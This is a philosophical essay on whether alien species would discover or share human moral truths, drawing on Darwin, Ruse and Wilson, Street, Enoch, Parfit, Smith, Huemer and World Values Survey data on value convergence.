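Kant imagined a planet whose inhabitants could only think aloud. They would hardly need a rule against lying, but the supreme principle behind our rule would still bind them. Peter Railton, another naturalist in the Cornell group, gives a modern example. He holds that what is good for someone is, roughly, what a fully informed version of that individual would want for them, and that acting rightly means giving everyone's interests equal weight. An alien's interests might be very strange, but the same standard would apply to them as to ours.

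We can tell the two cases apart by imagining that humans and aliens both know everything about both species, and asking each what should happen on the aliens' planet. If they share one principle, they should give the same answer. If one species maximises happiness and the other follows the universal-law test, they may well still give different answers, because their disagreement was not about the facts of alien life.

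Even a single universal principle doesn't always make futures converge. "Everyone should put their own species first" has the same content for every reasoner, so it would count as a universal moral truth if it were true. But humans and aliens who both acted on it would be rivals. Their futures would converge only if the universal truth gave everyone a common aim, which "pleasure is good, whoever has it" does but Foot's theory doesn't.

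| Account | Content for aliens | Motive in aliens who know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalism (Nagel, Parfit, Enoch) | The same | Disputed; Nagel expects one, Enoch doesn't think it guaranteed |
| Kantian (Kant, Korsgaard) | The same for every being that reflects on its reasons | Yes, insofar as they are rational |
| Cornell realism (Boyd, Brink) | The same if alien words track the same property; otherwise different | Not guaranteed |
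| Aristotelian naturalism (Foot, Thompson) | Different for each life form, unless reason alone sets the standard | Towards their own kind's norms |
| Hedonist realism (Sinhababu) | The same, though the sources of pleasure differ | Usually towards their own pleasure; not guaranteed towards ours |
| Fixed human standard (Yudkowsky) | "Right" keeps its human meaning; aliens follow standards of their own | Only where evolution happened to give them similar concerns |

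## Estimating whether aliens would discover moral truths

A moral truth can hold for every species and still make no difference to a species that never discovers it. In *Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin described how other animals might come to have moral beliefs. He expected any animal with strong social instincts to acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. The process depends on memory. An animal that snatches food from a companion soon stops being hungry and hardly remembers the hunger, but its attachment to the companion lasts. When it recalls what it did, it feels that it should have followed the more lasting impulse. Once the group has language, its members can also tell each other how to behave, and habit strengthens the effect.

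Darwin did not expect every conscience to have the same content. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that "a superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent bee would come to see something wrong with the killing. In a note to a later edition, Darwin doubted that intelligence would lead to a gentler solution, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. His evidence doesn't settle the matter, since those societies may not have fully reflected on the practice.

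Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. This suggests that bees and humans might both follow the principle "serve the community" in different circumstances. But a human who understood hive life perfectly might still think the brothers' interests should count for something, and then the disagreement would be about the principle itself.

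### Aliens with other instincts

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse discussed extraterrestrial morality in a 1985 essay, *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* According to Asla (2017), Ruse doubts that the prohibition of rape, one of the strongest in human morality, would hold on every planet, but suggests that aliens might accept the principle of promoting the greatest happiness. Ruse's view of how morality evolved helps explain why he thinks aliens might share our most general principle but not one of our firmest rules.

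Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, traces human cooperation to two mechanisms. In kin selection, genes for helping relatives spread because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In reciprocal altruism, individuals benefit from helping others who later return the help. Calculating the likely return on every favour would take too long, so people evolved a shortcut, the belief that helping is simply right. The same could happen in a species with a very different anatomy, provided its members recognise their relatives and meet the same individuals repeatedly. Rules about sex, however, depend on how a species reproduces.

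Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, expect much less agreement. They argue that people think morally because of "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how the mind develops that make some beliefs much easier to acquire than others. Their main moral example is incest. Children who live closely together before the age of about six rarely feel sexual attraction to each other later, even if they are unrelated and their elders encourage them to marry, as happened in some Chinese households. This bias protects against inbreeding, although most people who have it know nothing about genetics.

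Since these biases come from the history of one species, Ruse and Wilson infer that another intelligent species would probably have different moral premises. They imagine aliens who consider cannibalism, incest, killing one's parents and eating one another's faeces highly moral. Many animals do some of these things to survive, and humans might also feel that such acts were right if our ancestors had not been meat-eating apes of the savanna.

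The incest research supports this conclusion only in part. It shows that selection can produce a particular moral aversion, but Ruse and Wilson acknowledge that such aversions are a small part of morality. They also list alien customs without giving the reasons for them. Aliens who eat their dead parents out of respect would be less foreign to us than aliens who think respect is worthless. Kracher (2006) makes the useful demand in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia* that imaginary aliens count in a moral argument only if they could exist in our universe, or very nearly so. We would then need to know how a species that thought it a duty to kill parents could keep its old members alive long enough to teach the young.

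Their theory does, however, offer an explanation for why humans might agree with each other but not with aliens. They argue that human cultures tend towards similar moralities because all humans have much the same epigenetic rules. But the theory also implies that genetic change can alter morality at the deepest level. A human-descended civilization that redesigned its own brains might remove the biases that had made human cultures alike, and could then become as foreign to us as the aliens.

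### The redundancy argument

Ruse and Wilson also argue that there are no objective moral truths. Ruse asks the reader to imagine two universes that are identical except that only one contains such truths. The same creatures evolve in both, through the same physical causes, and come to believe that they should love their neighbours, so the truths make no difference to what anyone believes. Ruse and Wilson conclude that objective morality would be redundant, and they think a real objective morality couldn't be redundant.

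Ruse once rejected this kind of argument by comparing the moral sense with eyesight. Eyes evolved too, but nobody infers that trees are an illusion. By 1984 he had changed his mind because he thought our ethics could easily have been quite different. The two also differ in that we can't explain why good eyesight helped our ancestors without mentioning the cliffs and leopards they saw, but we can explain why a sense of duty helped them by mentioning only how people treated each other and how many children they had.

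Even so, the conclusion is too strong, because showing that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true deprives the belief of support but doesn't make it false. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who took it would believe this whatever had happened in 1815, but the belief would still be true. Many realists would also deny that Ruse's second universe is possible, because they think that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, hold in every possible universe.

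Neither objection does much to show that aliens would discover moral truths. If moral beliefs would be the same whatever the moral truth was, only luck would make them correct, and the same would apply to any alien species whose beliefs had a similar origin. Ruse's example is that, for all we know, objective morality might require us to eat each other.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the most influential version of this worry. Her version concerns all judgments about what is valuable or what we have reason to do, including moral ones.

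1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on these judgments. Ancestors who felt strongly inclined to stay alive and look after their children left more descendants, and people today tend to think that survival is good and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers.
2. Realists think that evaluative truths don't depend on our judgments. They must therefore hold either that selection had no relation to those truths or that it had some relation to them.
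3. If there was no relation, selection pushed our judgments in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We might arrive, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.
4. If there was a relation, the obvious account of it is that ancestors who grasped the truths had more descendants. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a better rival. Judging that one should feed one's children makes one more likely to feed them, and so to have grandchildren, whether or not the judgment is true. The rival explains the same facts without the extra truths.
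5. Realists must therefore accept either that most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken or that their view conflicts with the best science. Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

A realist might answer that people have been correcting their inherited values through reflection for thousands of years. Street replies that we can assess an evaluative judgment only by relying on others. Someone who gives up a prejudice because it is unfair is relying on a belief about fairness, and selection influenced that belief too. If our evaluative judgments as a whole are unreliable, comparing them with one another will make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

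Street's examples of how evolution could have given us different values also apply to aliens. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should sometimes kill another male's offspring. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and hardly at all about our own survival. Suppose that lion-like aliens reflect for a million years, learning all the relevant facts and removing every contradiction from their values. They might give up killing cubs when it weakens the pride, but still think that another male's cubs have no claim on them. Humans who reflect equally well might become more certain that every child has such a claim. Both species could end up with consistent, carefully examined values. Each could explain the other's values as a product of unfortunate origins, and we couldn't tell from their confidence which species was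 right.

Asla recounts a story by the philosopher Joel Kupperman about meeting such a species. The Throgs, who are no more intelligent than humans but have better technology, conquer Earth and find that they enjoy watching humans being skinned alive. A delegation of human philosophers tries to persuade them that this is wrong. The Throgs consider each argument carefully but are not convinced. They think that duties can arise only from agreements between equals or from the conditions of Throg life, and that humans are neither their equals nor Throgs. Asla thinks their conduct is unreasonable only if morality is objective, persons have intrinsic value, this value outweighs other persons' pleasure, and humans are persons. The philosophers need the Throgs to accept all of this, but a Throg who began with no concern for outsiders might never find a reason to.

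If Street's argument is right, reflective aliens and humans could end up with different values, but the argument doesn't establish how often this would happen. Two species with similar starting values could reflect in isolation and reach similar conclusions. Species with very different starting values could also come to agree if reflection can do more than compare existing judgments, as several of Street's critics believe.

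### If survival is good

David Enoch accepts that selection didn't favour moral beliefs for their truth, but thinks they could still have ended up roughly true. He supposes that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. Selection tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, so if survival is good, many of those beliefs will be roughly true. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation. Low air pressure, for example, explains why a falling barometer and rain go together, though neither causes the other. For Enoch, the goodness of survival similarly explains why moral beliefs and moral truths go together, and reasoning can correct many of the remaining errors.

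Street objects that selection would have led us to believe "survival is good" even if it were false, so Enoch isn't entitled to assume it. Enoch replies that nobody can defend a basic way of forming beliefs without relying on it at some point. We can't check whether our senses are reliable, for example, without using them. He concedes that it remains a small miracle that selection happened to favour something good.

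If the explanation works for humans, it should also work for aliens, since every evolved species descends from survivors. But it leaves open whose survival is good and how to weigh one creature's survival against another's. Selection gives each species a special concern for its own young, so humans and aliens could both correctly believe that survival is good and still fight over the same planet.

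A philosopher among Darwin's bees could also use the explanation. She might argue that the survival of the hive is good and that killing their brothers helps the hive survive, so the bees' sense that they ought to kill them is probably close to the truth. Any species can defend its starting values in this way, so we can't use the explanation to tell which species has found the truth. It can reassure people who already trust their values, but it gives little reason to expect different species to agree.

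### Principles that selection would not favour

Other realists put more trust in reason. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that natural selection gave humans a general ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. The ability spread because it helped people solve practical problems, but they can also use it on questions that don't affect survival, which is how they came to do pure mathematics. They might discover moral truths in the same way.

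Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer developed this reply in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They start from Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Selection would hardly favour people who acted on this principle, since parents who gave a stranger's child the same weight as their own would probably leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that Street's argument does not undermine the principle, and that the best explanation for our accepting it is that we recognise its truth through reason. If so, reasoning beings that evolved differently, such as Sidgwick's superior bee, could presumably discover it too.

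Ruse's account of evolved morality supports part of this. He expects people's sense of obligation to be stronger towards relatives than towards strangers, and to disappear when others never give anything in return. But he doubts that many people believe in equal concern for everyone, even if they say they do. He suspects that most would feel moral disgust at someone who spent everything on strangers' children while their own family went without. If people profess the principle without believing it, there is little belief to explain by appeal to reason.

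Guy Kahane has raised two further difficulties for the impartial principle. It may be an extension of concerns that selection did favour, such as sympathy for family and friends, once people start asking for consistency. It also doesn't tell us what is good for anyone, so to apply it we need further beliefs, for instance that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and these have obvious evolutionary explanations. If evolutionary arguments discredit such beliefs, we are left with a duty to promote everyone's good equally and no idea of what that good is. Street would add that we still need to know why an ability that evolved for practical problems could detect independent moral truths.

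This reply nevertheless gives the best reason to think aliens would discover the same truths as us. A species can't build spacecraft without being able to reason about things it has never encountered, and a mind that can do this can probably notice that it is one individual among many. It is less clear what the species would conclude from this. It might decide that nobody's good matters from the point of view of the universe, or that this point of view has no authority over what it does. If its members lived in hives and hardly had separate interests, it might give equal weight to colonies rather than individuals. So it seems fairly likely that many scientific civilizations would at least consider something like Sidgwick's principle, but much less likely that they would all accept it and mean the same thing by it.

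### Which moral species are possible

Erik Wielenberg, another realist, questions whether the species in Street's examples could exist. In a passage of *Robust Ethics* (2014), quoted and discussed in Searle's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* (2015), he points out that lions and bonobos don't have nuclear families, whereas bonds between human parents helped our ancestors raise slow-growing children. Perhaps a species has to evolve along broadly human lines to have moral beliefs. Wielenberg finds social insects so unlike us that it is hard to say whether the laws of nature would allow a moral species of that kind. If they wouldn't, our ability to imagine moral bees doesn't show that moral beliefs could easily have been different.

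Searle objects that this might make humans the only species in the universe able to perceive moral truth, when we have learned from astronomy to expect nothing special about our position. Intelligent aliens may well need a long childhood to learn what their parents know, but Searle is sure that a biological species could pass knowledge directly to its young, even though he can't imagine one. He also notes that artificial intelligences could copy what they learn to each other. His inference that humans might be unique goes further than Wielenberg does, since a path unlike that of lions or bonobos need not be uniquely human. Elephants, for example, have long childhoods and help to raise each other's calves.

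But Searle has found a real cost in the reply. Using "moral species" for any species that has moral beliefs, we can split the chance of discovery into two factors:

P(discovers the truths) = P(is a moral species) × P(discovers the truths | is a moral species).

If only something like human family life can produce a moral species, moral species will be fairly similar, and the second factor may be high. But fewer species will then develop moral beliefs, which lowers the first factor. Wielenberg's reply could therefore defend human moral knowledge against Street's argument even if most civilizations in the galaxy have no moral beliefs.

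In his 2019 talk *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, the historian of science Robert Richards agrees with Darwin that morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that moral judgments are objective and bind everyone. He claims that we can't coherently conceive of an alien morality fundamentally different from our own.

This challenge applies to Ruse and Wilson's claim that nobody can translate the ethical code of one species into that of another. If we couldn't translate any of an alien code, it is hard to see why we would call it an ethical code and not, say, an elaborate form of etiquette. Their own examples, such as a duty to kill one's parents, are also quite easy to translate. To recognise a rule as moral, we probably need to find something familiar in it, such as guilt when people break it or some connection with the good of others.

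Richards's claim that every morality must contain a shared core may be only a fact about the word "moral". Suppose that aliens organise their lives around a code so unlike ours that we refuse to call it a morality. They would still teach it to their children, and it would still determine how they treat us. If the shared core is very general, such as concern for the good of one's community, it does not rule out killing one's brothers, since Darwin's bees have that concern and kill theirs. Richards's claim would support convergence only if the core were detailed enough to settle questions like that.

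### The comparison with mathematics

Parfit's reply depends on comparing ethics with mathematics, as does the common expectation that aliens who can do physics should be able to do ethics. Ruse thinks ethics and mathematics differ. People who believed that 2 + 2 = 5 had fewer descendants than those who believed that 2 + 2 = 4. Selection therefore seems to have favoured mathematical beliefs because they were true, but it is hard to say the same of moral beliefs.

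Justin Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge* (2012) argues that this contrast is mistaken. Suppose that one lion is hiding behind a bush and another lion is hiding behind a second bush. Someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays away, while someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks over and is killed by the lions. We can describe the danger without mentioning numbers: there is a lion, there is another lion that is not the first, and there are no others. The lions would be just as dangerous if numbers didn't exist. The usefulness of arithmetic therefore shows that selection favoured beliefs that matched the facts about lions, but not that it favoured true beliefs about independently existing numbers. If evolution discredits moral realism because selection would have produced the same beliefs without the moral facts, it discredits realism about mathematics in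 the same way.

A moral realist might welcome this, since few people want to give up mathematics. But it also changes what we can infer about aliens. We expect them to add correctly because they too have to deal with separate objects and will suffer if they miscount. That reason holds whether or not numbers exist. By the same reasoning, we should expect moral agreement where moral mistakes would harm every species in similar ways. Constant cheating harms every society, so rules against it may be as widespread as elementary arithmetic. It is much harder to think of a way that wrongly believing the suffering of outsiders doesn't matter would harm every species that believed it. On such questions, morality is closer to advanced set theory, where mathematicians disagree about which axioms to accept and a wrong choice doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

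Clarke-Doane also considers whether we could easily have had false beliefs. Basic mathematical truths couldn't have been different, and if evolution was also bound to give us our basic mathematical beliefs, we couldn't easily have got them wrong. Moral beliefs can be defended in the same way only if evolution was more or less bound to produce them too. Ruse and Wilson think it wasn't, while Wielenberg suspects that the range of possible moral species is narrower than it looks. Even if Wielenberg is right about creatures like us, a belief that was inevitable for social apes may be rare among species with a different ancestry.

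In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane identifies a further difference between mathematics and ethics. Accepting many standards can end a dispute in mathematics, but in ethics it doesn't settle what to do. Euclid's geometry contains an axiom about parallel lines that other geometries reject. Mathematicians now treat these geometries as descriptions of different structures and don't ask which one is true. Some philosophers think the same about rival set theories. If aliens preferred another set theory, we could say that they were studying another part of mathematics, and both sides could be right. But if we said that killing the bees' brothers is wrong by our standard and right by theirs, we would still have to decide whether to stop the killing.

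In *Klaatu Barada Nikto*, Ruse (2015) thinks that real aliens might differ considerably from us even in logic and mathematics, as well as in morality. By contrast, the alien visitor in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a film he discusses, thinks so much like a human that he can rent a room in Washington without attracting attention.

### What agreement with aliens would show

So far the question has been whether moral truths would lead aliens to agree with us. We can also ask what we should conclude about moral truth if we met aliens and found that they did agree. Let U be the hypothesis that there are universal moral truths, and A the discovery that an alien species shares our main moral beliefs. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that we give U a probability of 0.5 before contact, that agreement has a probability of 0.3 if there are universal truths, and that it has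 a probability of 0.1 if there are none. By Bayes' theorem,

P(U | A) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Agreement is three times as likely if U is true as if it is false, so it would raise the probability of U from 0.5 to 0.75. Disagreement would be weaker evidence. It has a probability of 0.7 if U is true and 0.9 if it is false, so it would only reduce the probability of U from 0.5 to about 0.44. Someone who already expects most aliens to miss the truth shouldn't lose much confidence in U after meeting some who did.

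The calculation changes if we learn how the aliens evolved. Suppose that one alien species in ten evolved under social pressures much like ours, with slow-growing young and repeated dealings between the same individuals, and that this proportion is the same whether or not U is true. Such species would often agree with us even if U were false. The figures below are again illustrative and fit the overall probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1.

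| What we know about the aliens' evolution | Chance of agreement if U is true | Chance of agreement if U is false | Probability of U after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Social pressures much like ours | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Very different pressures | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

If the aliens have a history like ours, their agreement with us raises the probability of U only from 0.50 to 0.55, because evolution alone would probably have made them agree. If their history was very different, the same agreement raises it to 0.84. On these figures, agreement would also raise the chance that the aliens had evolved like us from 10% to about 30%, so people should examine the aliens' family life before concluding from the agreement that moral realism is true.

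If Ruse's redundancy argument is right about aliens as well as humans, moral truths make no difference to what any species believes, so the two chances of agreement are equal in every row and agreement is no evidence for U. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, the chances differ most for principles that selection wouldn't favour. A shared rule against theft would be very weak evidence, since even the paperclip and staple societies would have one. It would be much stronger evidence if a hive species had given up killing brothers that it had no practical reason to spare, and gave as its reason that their good mattered as much as anyone's.

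Agreement with a second alien species would raise the probability of U from 0.75 to 0.9, but only if the two cases were independent. If both species had evolved like us, or had been talking to each other for a thousand years, the second agreement would raise the probability much less.

Aliens might also agree with each other but not with us. Mulgan's explanation for the silence of the galaxy requires advanced species to share certain motives. Mulgan accepts that these motives may rest on values that many humans reject, and even mentions the conviction that nothing is worth doing. If ten species with unrelated histories had independently reached such a view, that would be good evidence that there was something to discover and that humans had not yet discovered it.

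## Checking whether reflection brings different starting points together

Nobody has met an alien species, so the only evidence on whether reflection brings moral beliefs together comes from humans. Philosophers have asked what perfectly informed and rational people would agree on, but no such people exist. Historians and survey researchers have recorded how values changed among ordinary people, most of whom reflected very little.

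### What Smith and Parfit claim

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the most ambitious claim, that something is desirable only if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism. He had some confidence that people in that condition would agree. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) spells out the condition. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes adequately imagining the options and making their desires fit together. This description doesn't specify what the person should end up wanting, so Smith could turn out to be wrong that such people would agree.

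Smith used "everyone" to mean every possible reasoner, and *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why. Suppose every actual person wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by accident, because they might all have wanted something else. Smith thought such an accident could not make anything objectively desirable. His claim therefore covers aliens, even imaginary ones, and one perfectly rational dissenter would refute it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* presses this point with Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, who might reason faultlessly and still have no wish to give up crime.

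Agents can also agree in Smith's original sense and still come into conflict. Sobel notes that if all fully rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, their desires would count as converging, because each would want the same thing for itself. Two species that converged in this way could still fight over habitable planets.

Smith answered the objection that people's tastes differ by arguing that someone who prefers beer can agree that people who prefer wine have a reason to drink wine. Sobel points out that this works only for tastes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty. To converge, fully rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on all the ideals, but an alien might regard cruelty as a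 matter of taste.

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that nearly everyone would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth might not meet the condition about concepts, since their word "good" may not express our concept. If aliens have no concept that matches ours, we can't use Parfit's claim to predict what they will believe.

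Smith and Parfit also differed about what would follow if convergence failed. Smith held in 1994 that there would then be no reasons of the kind that justify actions. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it would mean that nobody has a reason to avoid pain unless all rational beings would agree. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that moral commitments don't depend on expecting all rational agents to come to accept them. On this view, someone can go on opposing cruelty even if a perfectly rational Dalek, one of the murderous aliens in the television series *Doctor Who*, would never come to oppose it.

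Parfit thought that if we had good reason to expect deep disagreement even under ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that people can recognise normative truths by intuition. The truths might still exist, but we couldn't claim to have found them.

Parfit supported his optimism by arguing that the best versions of three rival theories agree: Kant's, consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and contractualism (which judges them by principles that nobody could reasonably reject). The review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his image of people "climbing the mountain on different sides". The agreement is impressive if it is real, but Parfit had to revise the theories considerably to get it. The theories also influenced one another as they developed, within a few centuries of mostly European philosophy. And theories that imply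 the same verdicts for different reasons may well conflict over choices that no human has faced.

### Why Smith gave up his argument

Smith no longer defends his 1994 argument. He had assumed that people would converge through reflective equilibrium, which means revising general principles and judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit. To show what is wrong with this assumption, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist.

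If only one of them is an ideal reasoner, we need to say which. The natural answer is the one whose starting premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But Smith had defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would agree on, so this answer is circular. He had earlier tried to solve this by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he couldn't identify either fault without first assuming which conclusions were right.

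Parfit's condition about distorting influences has a similar weakness. Self-interest and prejudice are uncontroversial examples. But a utilitarian might say that a parent's love for a child distorts the parent's judgment of how much strangers matter, while many other people would call that love an insight. If we count an influence as distorting whenever it leads to the wrong answer, Parfit's claim becomes trivial.

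Smith now offers a different argument, which starts from what an agent is. For some kinds of thing, what the thing is sets the standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in feeding off its host. Smith thinks agents are like this too, and that the standard for being a good agent implies moral obligations for every possible reflective agent. This resembles Korsgaard's argument from the nature of reflection, and the "shmagent" who doesn't care about being a good agent is a problem for both. Even if Smith's argument shows what aliens ought to do, it gives little reason to expect that they would work this out.

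### The liberal trend in history

Smith's confidence in 1994 rested partly on past moral arguments, such as those over slavery, that had once seemed deadlocked but ended in agreement. Huemer (2016) makes a much fuller historical case in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He calls a moral outlook liberal if it recognises persons as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that human values have moved in this direction for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries.

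The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery. Attitudes to torture, conquest, execution and votes for women have changed in the same direction. Huemer thinks these changes can't be random drift, because they fit a single coherent outlook, have continued for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.

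Biological evolution is too slow to explain the trend. American states still enforced racial segregation in the 1960s, and attitudes changed within a few decades, but not because racists had fewer children. Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have a fallible ability to see this. In any generation, a few people are a little less biased than the rest. John Locke, for instance, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Because such reformers tend to reason better and have more influence than their opponents, society moves partway towards their views, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

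This is a good account of how a society could approach the moral truth without anyone seeing all of it. If it is right, it also gives some reason to hope that aliens and humans would come to share values, since nothing in it refers to human biology. But it depends on both the claim that values are converging and the claim that people's grasp of moral truth explains why.

### What the value surveys found

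*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes convergence, which is a fall in how much opinions vary, from the change in opinions that we have seen. If every country became more tolerant by the same amount, countries would still differ as much as before.

The best data come from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world in waves since 1981. Forethought cites the survey's finding that people become more secular as their societies industrialise, and care more about self-expression as their economies come to depend on knowledge. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested for convergence directly. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2022, to 40 questions that appeared in every wave. For each question, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by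 country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages to measure how far apart the countries were.

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 survey questions. The spread in their answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The main cause was a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest. The result also appears in a fixed group of 33 countries between the 1990s and the 2000s, so new countries joining the survey don't explain it.

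| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada; Hong Kong | 0.49; 0.29 | 0.74; 0.44 | Grew from 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Is obedience important in a child? | Australia; Pakistan | 39%; 32% | 18%; 49% | Grew from 7 to 31 points |
| Is responsibility important in a child? | Canada; Hong Kong | 53%; 19% | 47%; 52% | Shrank from 34 to 5 points |

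Attitudes to homosexuality became more liberal in both places, as Huemer's trend suggests, but at different speeds, so they also diverged. Obedience is a bigger problem for him. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but Pakistanis came to put more weight on obedience while Australians came to put less.

Even so, these findings are weaker evidence against Huemer than they look. When a moral reform spreads from country to country until all have adopted it, disagreement between countries rises before it falls. If a fraction *p* of countries has adopted the reform, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at the beginning and end and greatest when half have adopted it. Countries probably disagreed more about slavery in 1850 than in 1700, when almost every state tolerated it. Attitudes to homosexuality might be at a similar halfway stage. The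 divergence has also slowed, and countries in the same region have grown more alike. Forty years is short by Huemer's standards, and the questions on which countries diverged most concern sex, family life and death, while his best evidence concerns slavery and violence. But the findings do count against the idea that contact and prosperity are enough to bring human values together.

### Other explanations of the trend

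Some of the agreement Huemer describes clearly came about without anyone discovering a moral truth. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the US government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries similarly gave up the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. People who conform under pressure do so only outwardly at first, but later generations often come to hold the new view sincerely.

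In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan also describes an experiment in which Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light in a dark room and asked how it was moving. Their answers differed widely when they gave them individually, but converged when they had to answer in front of a group. The light was stationary, so they had converged on a false answer.

Huemer would reply that a collection of local pressures can't explain why so many countries changed in the same direction on so many issues. Even if industry made slavery unprofitable, he objects, we would need separate explanations for women's suffrage, democracy and so on, all operating at the same time by coincidence. But a single cause could have many effects. Forethought suggests that post-industrial societies may favour liberal and egalitarian views in general, perhaps because societies with such views do better economically,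 and that globalisation rewards agreement because agreement makes trade easier and war less likely. Hassan similarly appeals to the social function of equality. If people embraced equality because it protected the weak from the strong, we would expect them to extend it as they found new ways for it to do so. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) and the book *Moral Teleology* also argue that anti-realists can explain the history better than Huemer can.

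None of these rival explanations is fully satisfactory. If wealth makes people liberal, it should do so everywhere, but Jackson and Medvedev found that in Europe richer countries had more distinctive values, and they found no clear effect in Asia or Africa. Huemer still needs to show that moral insight caused most of the shift toward liberal values, which a list of abolition dates can't do. Sobel had already asked Smith for the same kind of evidence. Many of the arguments that produced agreement in the past had factual or logical flaws, appealed to religious authority, or addressed people who were in no position to object.

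We may also be judging the past by the standards it produced. Modern people hold modern values, so history seems to them to have been moving towards the right ones. Forethought adds that if China had industrialised first, people today might be less individualistic and equally pleased with their progress. Someone who gives animal suffering great weight could reasonably describe the last century as a moral disaster, because factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms.

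Forethought's most important point for an argument about reflective civilizations is that humans have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today may agree as much as they do because few of them have reflected much. The analogy can't establish that their values will diverge, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers to one place. But it does explain why present agreement is poor evidence of where people will end up after more reflection.

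Health illustrates how agreement might break down. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people and someone who thinks that only getting what they want is good for them will both support curing diseases, because health is useful for both aims. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would consider a terrible waste.

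### Where ideal reflection might end

Even if people reflected for as long as they liked and made no factual or logical errors, their conclusions would still depend on where they began, unless reflection could correct any starting point. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses characters whom reflection seems unable to correct, which she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. Parfit invented a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on the Wednesday, knowing how much the agony will hurt. Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants only to maximise other people's suffering, and whose desires are completely consistent.

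Parfit thought the first man's preferences were plainly irrational. Street thinks both characters are very strange but have made no mistake, because what matters to anyone depends on the values they start with. If she is right, Smith's original claim is false, since one such character is enough to refute it.

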